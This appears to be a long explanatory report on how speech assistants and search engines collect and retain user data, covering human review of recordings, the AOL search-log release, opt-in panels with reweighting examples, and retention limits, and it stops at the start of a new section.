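# Improving speech and search services without collecting raw user data

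## Why do speech and search services keep what users say and type?

Speech assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and the Google Assistant turn a spoken request into text, work out what the speaker wants, and then answer or act. Search engines do something similar with typed words, phone keyboards guess the next word, and conversational AI assistants now do part of each of these jobs. All these services make mistakes, and companies usually reduce them by studying earlier requests. They have therefore kept raw user data, which means recordings, transcripts, queries and clicks stored as they occurred, with one record per event.

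Records of what users say and type are useful because they show what people really say and want, and they are sensitive for the same reason. People ask search engines about symptoms and debts, and smart speakers sometimes record family quarrels that nobody meant to share. Engineers have developed several ways to improve a service without storing these records. Whether any of them is adequate depends on what the company wanted the records for.

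### From the request to the log

Amazon (2019) described how its Echo smart speaker handles a voice request in a letter to US senator Christopher Coons. The Echo holds only a short stretch of sound in memory, which it keeps overwriting, and compares that sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". When the two match, or when someone presses a button, the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers. Speech recognition software there turns the audio into text, and other software interprets it. The stream closes once the system determines that the speaker has finished.

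A spoken request to Alexa leaves two files, one of audio and one of text. Amazon tied them to the customer's account and kept them until the customer deleted them, partly so that people could check how Alexa had transcribed their requests. It also kept a record of what Alexa did in response, such as ordering a pizza, and the outside firm behind the pizza service might keep its own. The phone app could add the user's location. A child's recordings were linked to a profile with a name, birth date and gender, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) from the FTC, the US consumer regulator. Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, the regulator pointed out, so anything the company keeps after that serves some other purpose.

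Apple keeps less user data, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026). Some requests never leave the phone, and others go to Apple's servers as audio, which Apple does not store unless the user has opted in. Apple does store the transcript, the category of the request, whether Siri completed it, technical details of the device and, if the user allows it, an approximate location. The phone may also send the names of contacts and apps to help Siri recognise them. Apple attaches a random identifier that changes several times an hour instead of the account name.

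A search leaves a simpler record. A Google privacy booklet from around 2007 shows the single line that a search for "cars" added to the company's log. The line began with an IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a customer's connection, which shows the user's rough location. Then came the date and time to the second, the query, the browser and operating system, and the number of a cookie, a small file that lets the site recognize the browser on later visits. Google's *Key terms* gives almost the same example, with a much newer browser. Search engines can also log which result the user clicked and how far down the page it was.

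That line doesn't contain a name, but the same cookie number appears in other lines, so the company can see that the same computer was used to search for cars on Monday and divorce lawyers on Tuesday.

### What the records are for

Companies tend to group their reasons for keeping logs under a single phrase, such as "to improve our services". Separating these reasons helps because they require quite different things from the data.

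People usually think of training as the reason services keep this data. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken in them, and somebody has to supply the words. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* describes how Amazon staff transcribed and annotated recordings from customers' homes and fed them back into the software. The recordings have to sound like real use. Richard Ford, a scientist at the security firm Forcepoint, says in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) that the best training data includes barking dogs and people changing their minds halfway through. He said a company could pay volunteers, but doubted that this would produce truly realistic speech. Text can also train a model without any audio, and Apple uses Siri transcripts to adjust Siri and its search and translation models. A search engine can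 get some of its labels from clicks instead of transcribers, since a click on the third result suggests that it should have ranked higher. Training takes a great many examples, but it seldom matters whose they are.

A service can measure its accuracy with a small sample of requests, but someone has to establish the right answer for each one. Until August 2019, Apple's reviewers did this for a small sample of Siri requests. Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) lists what they checked: whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether the software had recognized the words correctly, and whether its answer suited the request. Google's engineers could often judge search rankings from what users did next instead. If most people clicked the top result, the ranking was good, and if they went to the next page or typed something else, it was not.

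Logs also show which words and topics people have started to use. In an example from Google's booklet, a user who types "David Beckam" gets the suggestion "David Beckham" because the logs show which spelling is more common. iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019) mentions a similar use of Siri transcripts, to find common usage patterns. A company needs only totals for this purpose, so it is well suited to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person can affect a published figure.

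Fixing faults is more difficult. Google's *Privacy Policy* mentions both tracking outages and troubleshooting problems that users report. An outage shows up in the totals, but a problem such as a customer's alarm failing to ring involves one request, on one device, at one time. An engineer who cannot see that request may have no evidence to work from.

Fighting fraud requires the most user data. Google wrote in its booklet that some search patterns repeat hourly, others monthly and a few yearly, and that old data helps its staff tell a new habit among real users from an attack. Staff also look for people who use fake links and traffic to raise a site's ranking. They can detect a program that sends ten thousand queries from one address, but not if they keep only the total number of queries. Outsiders can't easily judge how much old data this work requires, because Google withheld the details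 on security grounds.

Methods that reveal only totals across many users can probably replace raw user data for finding new words, and perhaps for much of training. They are little help in diagnosing a single failed request or detecting a bot.

### Word error rate, and why unusual speech needs the most data

Speech engineers usually state accuracy as a word error rate, WER = (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substituted words, D of deleted words, I of inserted words, and N of words spoken. Suppose someone says "set an alarm for half past six on Monday morning" and the recogniser writes "set alarm for half past six on a Sunday morning". It has dropped "an", added "a" and put "Sunday" for "Monday", making three errors in ten words, or a word error rate of 30 percent. The first two errors are harmless and the third sets the alarm for the wrong day, but all three count equally. Calculating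 the rate requires a correct transcript for comparison, which is one reason companies hire people to listen to recordings.

An average error rate can also look fine while the service fails some of its users. Suppose 100 people talk to a speech recogniser equally often, and it gets 5 percent of words wrong for 98 of them and 40 percent wrong for the other two. The overall error rate is 5.7 percent, although two of the people can hardly use the service.

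Random sampling is slow to collect uncommon voices, and a model trained on few of them has little chance to learn them. In its letter to Senator Coons, Amazon listed region, dialect, surroundings, age, speech impairments and whether someone is a native speaker as things that change how a word sounds. The FTC argued, for example, that children's speech patterns differ from those of adults and that this made their recordings valuable to Amazon. Rare words present much the same problem. If a surname comes up once in a million requests, a random sample of 100,000 will most likely not contain it, and a company that wants fifty examples has to go through about fifty million requests.

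Many distinct search queries are rare, typed by only a few people. Clicks from ten thousand people can show which result is best for a query, but clicks from two people show almost nothing, so the search engine has to use data from similar queries. A company that wants to serve people who make rare searches therefore has a reason to keep everything. But a query only one person would type, or an unusual voice, is also the easiest to trace back to that person.

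### What the AOL release showed about codes and names

On 31 July 2006 the internet company AOL posted three months of search logs on a public research site. AOL meant the files for researchers, but anyone could download them without a password. The logs contained 21,011,340 new queries made from 657,426 accounts between 1 March and 31 May, or about 32 queries per account. These figures come from the World Privacy Forum's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006), which the American privacy group addressed to the FTC two weeks after the release.

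AOL had replaced account names with numbers, in a column headed "AnonID". The other columns gave the query, the time and, if the user had clicked on a result, its rank and the site's address. The files grouped the queries by account, so a reader could go through three months of one household's searches in order.

Reporters at *The New York Times* identified AOL user number 4417749 by checking clues in her searches against phone-book listings. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who let the paper print her name. AOL took the files down around 7 August, but other people had already copied them, and the copies are still in circulation. The company's chief technology officer resigned that month.

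The column heading used the wrong term, and the mistake had consequences. Data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person in it by any means they were reasonably likely to use, and a phone book is surely such a means. AOL released pseudonymous data, in which a code replaced each account but still linked all of one person's records. Pseudonymous data is very often identifiable too, because someone can connect it to a particular person, either directly or by combining it with other information. Identifying Arnold required other information, but no single query had to reveal who she was, because the code let reporters combine hints from all her queries.

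Deleting the code would have broken up these trails, but it would not have made the file anonymous. MediaPost's *Court To AOL* reports that some of the queries contained names, addresses and phone numbers, and people do search for themselves. One answer is a frequency threshold, which releases a query only if enough different people have made it, but this loses the rare queries.

AOL's release is a useful test of what companies say about their own logs. Google told readers of its booklet that a cookie does not reveal who a user is and "only identifies a computer". AOL's numbers identified only accounts, yet the searches attached to them could reveal who a user was. In 2019 Apple labelled Siri requests with a random code for each device and cut the link after six months. Its linked records could therefore cover up to twice as long a period as those AOL published, although Apple kept them in-house.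 The current Siri identifier lasts for minutes, which is much stronger protection because few requests can be linked, but it does not help when a speaker gives a name and address in a request.

### The people who listened

Until 2019 few users seem to have realised that people reviewed such logs. In human review, or grading, someone listens to or reads a sample of requests to judge whether the system handled them correctly. In April of that year Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (2019) reported that Amazon had thousands of employees and contractors doing this in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two of them said a reviewer could get through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Most of the clips were dull, but reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help. Amazon told Newcomb that reviewers could not identify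 the customers. A screenshot seen by Bloomberg and described by Digital Trends showed the account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number.

In July, a reviewer working for a Google subcontractor let the Belgian broadcaster VRT hear more than a thousand Dutch-language recordings. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, thousands of people worldwide transcribed such clips, about a dozen of them in Flanders and the Netherlands. The journalists heard bedroom conversations, arguments, business calls and medical questions. One reviewer recalled hearing a woman in evident distress and having no clear rules on what to do. Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but the journalists still found several of the speakers through addresses mentioned in the clips, and a couple in Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild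 by voice alone. Reviewers also looked up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to get the spelling right, and often found out who was talking.

In 153 of the clips, nobody had said "Okay Google". The device had misheard something similar and started recording. These clips made up as much as 15 percent of what VRT heard, but the share among all recordings was probably lower. By VRT's account, Google sent reviewers the commands its software had trouble with, and stray conversation is likely to cause such trouble. In *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, Google called such errors rare and said it told reviewers not to transcribe background talk.

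Later that month a contractor for Apple described much the same. According to MacRumors' *Apple Suspends Program That Lets Employees Listen to Siri Recordings*, the recordings included confidential medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, and many came from accidental activations. Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) noted that some clips arrived with contacts, locations and app data attached. Reviewers were bound to hear some accidental recordings, because they had to decide whether the user had meant to wake Siri. Apple suspended grading, apologised in August, and said that in future its staff would listen only to recordings from people who had opted in. Reisinger's *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (2019) reported that Microsoft and Facebook had also used human reviewers.

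All three companies stressed that reviewers heard only a small share of recordings. Apple first put the share at less than 1 percent of daily activations and then, in the August statement, at less than 0.2 percent of requests. Google's figure was around 0.2 percent of audio snippets. Amazon gave no percentage, only "an extremely small number of interactions". Even at 0.2 percent, a person who makes ten requests a day can expect about seven a year to reach a reviewer if the sampling is random. A thousand reviewers working at the top speed Bloomberg reported would hear a million clips in a shift.

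Employees can also access far more recordings than they review. The FTC alleged that between August 2018 and September 2019, some 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa recordings, and that about half of them had no business need for it. Amazon disputed the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law, according to The Spokesman-Review. A company can restrict such access without changing what it collects. The alternatives go further by preventing access to the person's identity, the record itself, the span of time it covers, or any single contribution to a total.

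| Alternative | What it withholds from the company | What the company still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes in place of names | The identity, unless the content gives it away | Full records, linked for as long as the code lasts |
| Opt-in panel: only people who agreed take part | The record, for everyone outside the panel | Full records from the panel |
| Short retention period | The time span: anything older than the limit | Full recent records |
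| Frequency threshold | The record of a rare query, but only from those who receive the release; the company may still hold the log | Common queries and their counts |
| Differential privacy: random noise masks each person's effect | The single contribution, if the noise goes in on the user's device; otherwise only outsiders are kept from it | Approximate totals |
| Federated learning: devices train a shared model | The record, which stays on the device | Each device's changes to the model |
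| Secure aggregation, added to federated learning | The single contribution | The sum of all the changes |
| Trusted execution environment: a sealed part of a processor does the work | The record in readable form | The finished model or statistic |
| Synthetic data: a model writes or speaks the examples | The record, unless the model itself learned from real ones | Invented requests that resemble real ones |

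## Can people who agree to share their data replace collection from everyone?

A company that stops storing everyone's recordings can still ask some people for theirs. Those who agree form an opt-in panel, and the company uses their full records to measure accuracy and train its systems. But the people who agree may not talk or search like the people who refuse. The company can't easily check, because it has no recordings from those who refused.

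### Three ways to ask

The cheapest way to build a panel is a setting that ordinary users can switch on, like the one Google has for its Assistant. Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity* explains that the setting is off unless the user turns it on. Google then saves a recording whenever the device detects an activation, and on some devices the recording includes the few seconds before it. Trained reviewers transcribe and annotate samples that Google has detached from users' accounts. Google may delete recordings early once it no longer needs them, and it expects to need less audio for some languages over time.

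Google adopted an opt-in rule for human review of voice recordings after Dutch recordings leaked in 2019. In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, Google apologised for not making clear how it used people's data and said it had paused human transcription worldwide. Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again* describes a later email telling everyone who had used Google's voice services that they could now turn the setting on. An opt-in setting lets a company collect everyday requests from people's homes without paying them, but the company has little control over who agrees.

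Paying a recruited panel gives a company that control. The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project, which it started in 2022 with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Staff recruit adults with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, ALS or the effects of a stroke, partly through patient organisations. Participants give consent, then record themselves at home reading commands and sentences aloud and answering open questions. They receive up to $180, and a caregiver who helps receives up to $90. Project staff transcribe the recordings, and the university shares them with companies and researchers who sign an agreement on their use. A 2025 competition at the speech conference Interspeech used more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 participants. Apple also seems to use recruited participants, since in June 2026 it listed "dedicated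 studies" among the sources of training data for its newest models.

Common Voice collects speech recordings donated by the public. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, opened it in 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers listen to the clips. A clip counts as valid once two of them approve it. Ardila, Branson, Davis and colleagues reported 2,500 hours from more than 50,000 people in *Common Voice* (2020). By its release of March 2024, the collection had grown to about 31,000 recorded hours in 124 languages. Mozilla puts the recordings in the public domain and asks only that users not try to identify the speakers. Donors know exactly what they are giving, since they read a sentence off a screen and press a button. They also give up more than any Siri user does, because Mozilla can't recall a clip that strangers have already downloaded.

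Google's Project Euphonia also asks for donated speech, but keeps it inside the company. It recruited people with impaired speech through ALS organisations and a public sign-up form, and had them read phrases from a screen. *Disordered Speech Data Collection* (MacDonald, Jiang, Cattiau and colleagues, 2021) reports more than a million utterances from over 1,000 people, totalling more than 1,300 hours. The group is small compared with a search engine's users, but each person contributed over an hour of speech on average.

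Apple has a smaller version of the same idea in its settings. People who use Vocal Shortcuts or Voice Control, which operate a device by voice, can agree separately to share their audio under *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy*. Only Apple employees may listen to it. This is a sensible way to find unusual voices, because people who rely on these features are more likely than a random user to have one.

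### Apple's rules from 2019 to 2026

Before August 2019, reviewers listened to a sample of Siri recordings that could include any user's. Apple also used some of the recordings, with their transcripts, to train Siri. On 28 August 2019, Apple announced that it would stop keeping audio by default and would keep it only from users who opted in. Only Apple employees would listen to the recordings, and they would work to delete any that Siri had made by accident. Apple did not extend this choice to text, and said in the same statement that it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri.

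Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, the company may store all interactions with Siri and Dictation from people who opt in, including audio, transcripts, Siri's answers and the links they opened from its web results. Apple may keep these records for up to two years. It may keep a small subset reviewed by people for longer, with no set end date. The records carry the same rotating identifier as other Siri requests. Reviewers may also see the names of contacts or installed apps if these are relevant to the request. Apple promises that only employees will listen to audio, but it does not promise that only employees will read text.

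Apple still collects a good deal of Siri data from people who never opt in. Under its default terms of February 2026, it may keep everyone's Siri transcripts and request details for up to two years. Reviewers may read some of the transcripts, and Apple may keep those for longer. Apple does not store text dictated by users who haven't opted in. For Siri requests, opting in therefore mostly adds audio, since reviewers may read the transcripts either way. These terms are older than Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple released to the public on 14 September 2026.

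Apple introduced a new data-sharing request with Siri AI. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) describes a setup screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", with the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". People who agree let Apple use their interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Siri AI and Apple's other AI features. Apple had previously asked users only about improving Siri and Dictation.

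Several reporters thought Apple had broken a promise. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) argued that Apple needed customer data after all to make Siri AI work well. Furno (2026), in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l'entraînement de ses IA*, wrote that Apple was losing what had set it apart from its rivals, and noted that the French privacy page still carried the old promise after the American one had changed. They had grounds for this, because Apple wrote in June 2026 that it did not use private personal data or user interactions to train its foundation models. According to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, that promise stood until the end of August, when Apple added an exception for users who explicitly choose to help. Apple had also said in January 2025 that it used recordings from users who had opted in solely to improve Siri,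 according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Says Never Used Siri Data to Build Marketing Profiles* (2025).

Miller read the change differently, saying that Apple would collect the same types of data from people who opt in as before and had only added a purpose. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, presented both readings without choosing between them. They are compatible, since Miller was writing about what Apple collects and AppleInsider about what Apple had promised. But the new purpose matters to people who opt in, because a model that writes text can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, which is much less of a worry with a model that only transcribes. Oddly, the terms of 26 October do not mention foundation models. They may cover only the older setting, but a user who checked them would not learn about the new use.

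AppleInsider's claim about need is harder to support. In a comparison run by Apple, people preferred dictation by its newest on-device model 44.7 percent of the time and by its previous system 17.6 percent of the time. This was before Apple allowed user interactions into foundation-model training. The result shows that a company can make a large improvement without extra recordings, but it doesn't show what those recordings would have added, because the new model was larger and of a different design.

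### How the rules differ at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google treats speech and text differently, much as Apple does. It does not save Assistant audio by default, but it states on its safety pages that human reviewers, some from outside companies, read the text of queries. The setting for saving audio also does not control federated learning, which leaves the recordings on the device.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets looser rules for Gemini, the conversational assistant that has taken over much of the Assistant's work. People review some chats to improve the service unless the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting. Google normally keeps chats for 18 months, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. With the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and may still have people review them for safety reasons. If a user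 with the setting off sends feedback, Google may also collect the previous 24 hours of chats and keep what people review for up to three years. Google asks for separate consent before it uses Gemini audio to improve its services. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms, quotes a Google passage that applies this consent to stored recordings as well as future ones.

Amazon, by contrast, has staff review a small sample of Alexa interactions unless the customer opts out, according to The BL:UF's *Your Voice Assistant Doesn't Just Mishear You Sometimes*. Some customers could once avoid sending audio at all, through an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". It worked on three Echo models, only in the United States and only in English, and less than 0.03 percent of customers used it, according to an Amazon figure reported by SecurityWeek. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March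 2025, saying that Alexa's new generative features needed the processing power of its servers. Customers could still choose not to save recordings, the company said in a statement quoted by BGR. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) explained that Alexa then loses its personalisation features, because Amazon also deletes the voice profile that tells one member of the household from another.

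The change affected very few people, but it removed the only arrangement that did not depend on trusting Amazon to delete what it had received.

Microsoft introduced an opt-in for voice recordings in January 2021. Under the terms announced then, employees and contractors could listen to clips from people who agreed, and Microsoft would keep the clips for up to two years, or longer if someone had transcribed them. For Copilot, its conversational assistant, Microsoft used an opt-out instead. As of 2025, it said in its Copilot privacy FAQ that it could train on consumers' conversations unless they turned this off, with separate switches for text and voice.

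| Service | Audio | Text | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Apple stores it only from people who opt in | Apple stores Siri transcripts by default, and people may read some | Up to two years, longer for reviewed items |
| Google Assistant | Google saves it only if the user turns on a setting | People may read some queries by default | Saved audio stays for a period the user can set, or less |
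| Gemini | Google uses it for improvement only with consent | People may read some chats unless the user turns off Keep activity | 18 months by default, up to three years for reviewed chats |
| Alexa | Amazon saves it unless the customer refuses | People may review a small sample unless the customer refuses | Until the customer deletes it, or three or 18 months if the customer sets a limit |

The scandals of 2019 were about people listening to recordings, and consent rules still protect audio more strictly than text. That made some sense when a typical request was to set a kitchen timer, but it makes less sense when someone types a long conversation about a divorce.

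### How many people agree

Companies seldom publish the share of users who turn on audio sharing, so the best figures come from related fields. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps. The analytics firm Flurry found that about 4 percent of American users agreed in the first weeks, though the share rose later. More people may agree to share their speech, because helping Siri understand their own accent is more appealing than helping advertisers.

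Participation depends heavily on the default. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied an American scheme that tracked people unless they opted out, and found that only 0.23 percent of ad impressions came from people who had opted out. If few people opt in when they have to and hardly anyone opts out when they can, most are probably not expressing a firm view. A high participation rate under an opt-out rule is therefore poor evidence that users approve.

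Even if only 4 percent of users volunteer, a service with 100 million users would have a panel of four million people, who would produce far more recordings than it could transcribe. Large services almost always have enough volunteers to measure accuracy, but the problem is that those volunteers may not be representative of all users.

### Correcting a lopsided panel

Suppose a service has two equally large groups of users, A and B, who talk to it equally often. The recogniser gets 5 percent of words wrong for group A and 15 percent for group B. Group A makes up 80 percent of the panel, perhaps because its members have newer phones or more trust in the company. The panel's error rate and the true one are then:

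Panel: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percent

All users: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 percent

The company can correct this by reweighting, which gives each panel member a weight equal to their group's share of users divided by its share of the panel. Members of A get 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and members of B get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 15 = 10 percent, which is the correct figure.

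The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a panel of 1,000, the 200 members of group B now determine half the result, so a few unusual speakers among them can move it noticeably. A standard approximation by the survey statistician Leslie Kish puts a number on the loss. When the weights average 1, as they do here, one divides the size of the panel by the average squared weight:

0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625

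1,000 / 1.5625 = 640

The weighted panel is about as informative as a balanced one of 640 people, and its margin of error is √1.5625 = 1.25 times as wide as that of a balanced panel of the same size. If people's individual error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95 percent margin grows from about ±0.62 points to ±0.77. The company could recover the lost precision by recruiting about 560 more people in the same proportions. Alternatively, a paid panel would allow it to invite 500 people from each group from the start.

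Reweighting also requires the company to know how many of its users belong to each group. It may know their language and device, but it usually won't know their accent, and finding out would mean collecting sensitive facts about everyone. Common Voice asks donors for their age, sex and accent, but answering is optional and many leave the questions blank.

A worse problem remains when the groups are known exactly. Reweighting assumes that, within group B, the people who volunteered get the same error rate as the people who did not. Suppose 10 percent of group B volunteer and have an error rate of 15 percent, while the other 90 percent have a rate of 20, perhaps because people whom Siri constantly misunderstands see little point in helping it. The shortfall within a group is:

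(1 − share who agree) × (error rate of refusers − error rate of volunteers)

For group B this is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. The group's real error rate is 19.5 percent, and the rate for all users is 12.25 percent, but the weighted panel's estimate is still 10 percent. Weighting makes B's volunteers count for more, but it doesn't correct for how they differ from the people who refused. A bigger panel of the same sort of people would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. If 90 percent of group B agreed and the gap between volunteers and refusers stayed at 5 points, the group's shortfall would be half a point.

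Very large samples can still be unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Isakov and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that reached about 250,000 Facebook users a week. Although its organisers weighted the answers, in May 2021 the survey overstated the share of American adults with a first Covid-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A survey of about 1,000 more carefully recruited people came much closer.

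Health research has found a similar problem. UK Biobank invited about nine million people to join a long-term study, and 5.5 percent took part. Fry, Littlejohns, Sudlow and colleagues (2017) found that participants aged 70 to 74 had lower death rates than the general population, by 46 percent among men and 56 percent among women. These comparisons were between people of the same age group and sex, so weighting on those two traits could not have removed the difference. Neither study involved speech recognition, and the bias in a voice panel could be smaller or run in the opposite direction. For example, people with a speech impairment may be especially keen to help.

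A company can at least look for signs that its panel doesn't represent other users. Apple records whether Siri completed a request, even for users who have not opted in, so it could compare completion rates for panel members and other users in the same country and on the same device. A clear difference would show that the panel is unusual. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since Siri can complete a request it has misheard.

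### Which voices and searches a panel misses

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues, 2020) found a larger gap than the 10 points in the example. It tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white speakers. Apple's system had the highest rates, at 45 and 23 percent, and Microsoft's had the lowest, at 27 and 15 percent. The recordings were long conversations rather than requests to an assistant, and all five companies have since replaced their models, so the error rates are out of date. The study still shows that a panel can be useful, because recordings of 115 people were enough to reveal the gap.

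Deliberate recruitment can help close such gaps as well as find them. In *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested a recogniser that had an error rate of 3.4 percent on typical speech and 36.3 percent on speech from people with Parkinson's disease in the Speech Accessibility Project. Further training on recordings from 211 other participants reduced the second rate to 23.7 percent. In the 2025 competition, the winning team reached 8.11 percent on a larger and more varied set of the project's speakers. Recordings from a few hundred willing people clearly made a large difference, although the test sets differ, so not all of the progress is due to the extra data.

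Sometimes a company needs speech data only from the person who will use the model. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tobin and Tomanek, 2022) describes separate models built for 195 people with impaired speech. With 18 to 20 minutes of a person's own speech, 79 percent of the models became accurate enough for controlling a home by voice, compared with 63 percent with three to four minutes. Collecting speech at random from millions of users would have been a less direct way to achieve this.

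Opt-in panels work less well for search than for speech. If 1 percent of users join a panel and ten people type a particular query in a year, the chance that none of them is on the panel is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Targeted recruitment can add people with a certain accent, but it can't fill this gap because nobody knows in advance who will type a new query. Reweighting doesn't help either, because it can't add queries that are missing from the panel. For rare queries and individual faults, an opt-in panel misses most of the evidence.

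### Objections to relying on consent

Critics of the Siri AI prompt object to its design as well as its purpose. MacTechNews points out that the sharing button is blue and prominent, while the refusal button is grey. The grey button also reads "not now", which suggests that Apple will ask again. Evidence from cookie banners shows that such details affect consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Apple puts both choices on one screen and keeps sharing off until the user agrees, which is better than burying an opt-out in the terms. It could easily improve the prompt by adding a permanent "no".

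Software can fail to respect even a clear choice about sharing. Apple acknowledged in 2022 that a bug in iOS 15 had turned on recording-sharing for some people who had not chosen it. People also forget, or never learn, what their devices keep. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, almost half of whom did not know that the company was storing their recordings permanently. Occasional reminders would help, but they would probably also shrink the panel.

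Other people in the room are a bigger difficulty, because they haven't agreed to share their data. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, owners were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of their own. Google tells Gemini users to get permission before recording others in a live conversation. With Apple, the choice a person makes while setting up an iPhone also applies to any new Siri device they set up with it, so one person's agreement can also cover a speaker in the family living room.

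Accidental activations make this worse because even the owner didn't mean to speak to the device. Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix dialogue to seven smart speakers. As The BL:UF recounts, the speakers woke by mistake about 1.43 times per 10,000 words, and some recordings ran past ten seconds. At that rate, a speaker that picks up 20,000 words a day from people and the television would wake by mistake nearly three times a day. Most of the mistaken activations in the study did not recur when the researchers replayed the same audio, so an owner can't simply learn which phrases to avoid. A German team found more than 1,000 phrases that wake a major assistant by mistake, including the word "unacceptable" for Alexa. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri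 recordings, and a court gave final approval in October 2025.

An opt-in rule limits accidental recordings to homes where somebody agreed, which is better than collecting them everywhere. A reviewer may still hear a clip before anyone knows it was accidental and should be deleted. Engineers also need some of these recordings as examples of false triggers, so that they can prevent new ones. Google uses accidental Gemini activations for this purpose, depending on the user's settings. A paid panel could supply many such examples from people who have agreed to leave a microphone on and have warned their visitors.

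People may also behave differently once they know that someone might listen. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 percent after the revelations of US government surveillance in June 2013. A voice panel is a much milder form of observation, but its members may still ask their medical questions elsewhere. People who read sentences aloud for Common Voice also speak more carefully than someone calling to a device across a kitchen. Members who join a panel by turning on a setting probably soon forget about it and talk normally. This makes their recordings more realistic but their consent less meaningful, a trade-off that no panel design entirely avoids.

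The Speech Accessibility Project's 400 hours of speech came from 500 people, or about 48 minutes each. At up to $180 per person, an hour of speech costs up to about $225, before recruitment and transcription. A 100-hour test set would cost $22,500 in payments at that rate, which a large company could easily afford. Training a general recogniser from scratch takes far more audio. OpenAI trained the first version of its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours, which would cost about $150 million at the same rate. But OpenAI took that audio from the internet rather than from users of a voice assistant. A company can do the same for general training and use its paid panel for testing and for the voices that public recordings lack.

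## Does keeping data for a shorter time make the service worse?

A company can ask for consent before storing people's data and also limit how long it keeps the data. Apple does both with its two-year limit on Siri recordings from people who opt in. Old records should become less useful as news, slang and software change, so deleting them might not make the service much worse. The best evidence comes from search engines, because Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all changed their retention periods between 2008 and 2011, mostly under pressure from European regulators.

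### What a retention limit can mean

Under the strictest kind of limit, a company deletes the whole record, including the query, the click and any recording. Engineers can no longer train on it or use it as a test case. They also can't run this year's speech recogniser on last year's recordings, which is the clearest way to tell whether the software has improved or the requests have just become easier. The company keeps any totals it has already calculated, and traces of the deleted data may remain in models it has already trained.

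Search engines have more often removed identifiers, such as the IP address and cookie number, and kept the query and the click. This should do little harm to training, which seldom depends on whose searches they were. An IP address shows roughly where a search for "pizza" came from. Future of Privacy Forum's *Microsoft to delete full Search IP addresses after 6 months* pointed out that a search engine can work out the region immediately and keep only that. Removing identifiers harms fraud investigations more than it harms training.

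A company can also cut the link between one person's records by changing the code attached to them. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, gave an example in an April 2008 opinion on search engines. A user searches for "Woodhouse" and then clicks on results for the suggested spelling, "Wodehouse". To learn that the suggestion helped, the company has to link both actions to the same person, but it doesn't have to identify that person or keep the link after that search. It needs a much longer-lasting link to measure how often people return to a topic after a month or to tailor results to one person's habits.

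Some services delete data only if the user asks. Few people change default settings, so these services probably keep nearly everything and their training hardly suffers. The remaining data may be slightly skewed, since people are probably quicker to delete a question about a rash than one about the weather.

### Which queries need a long log

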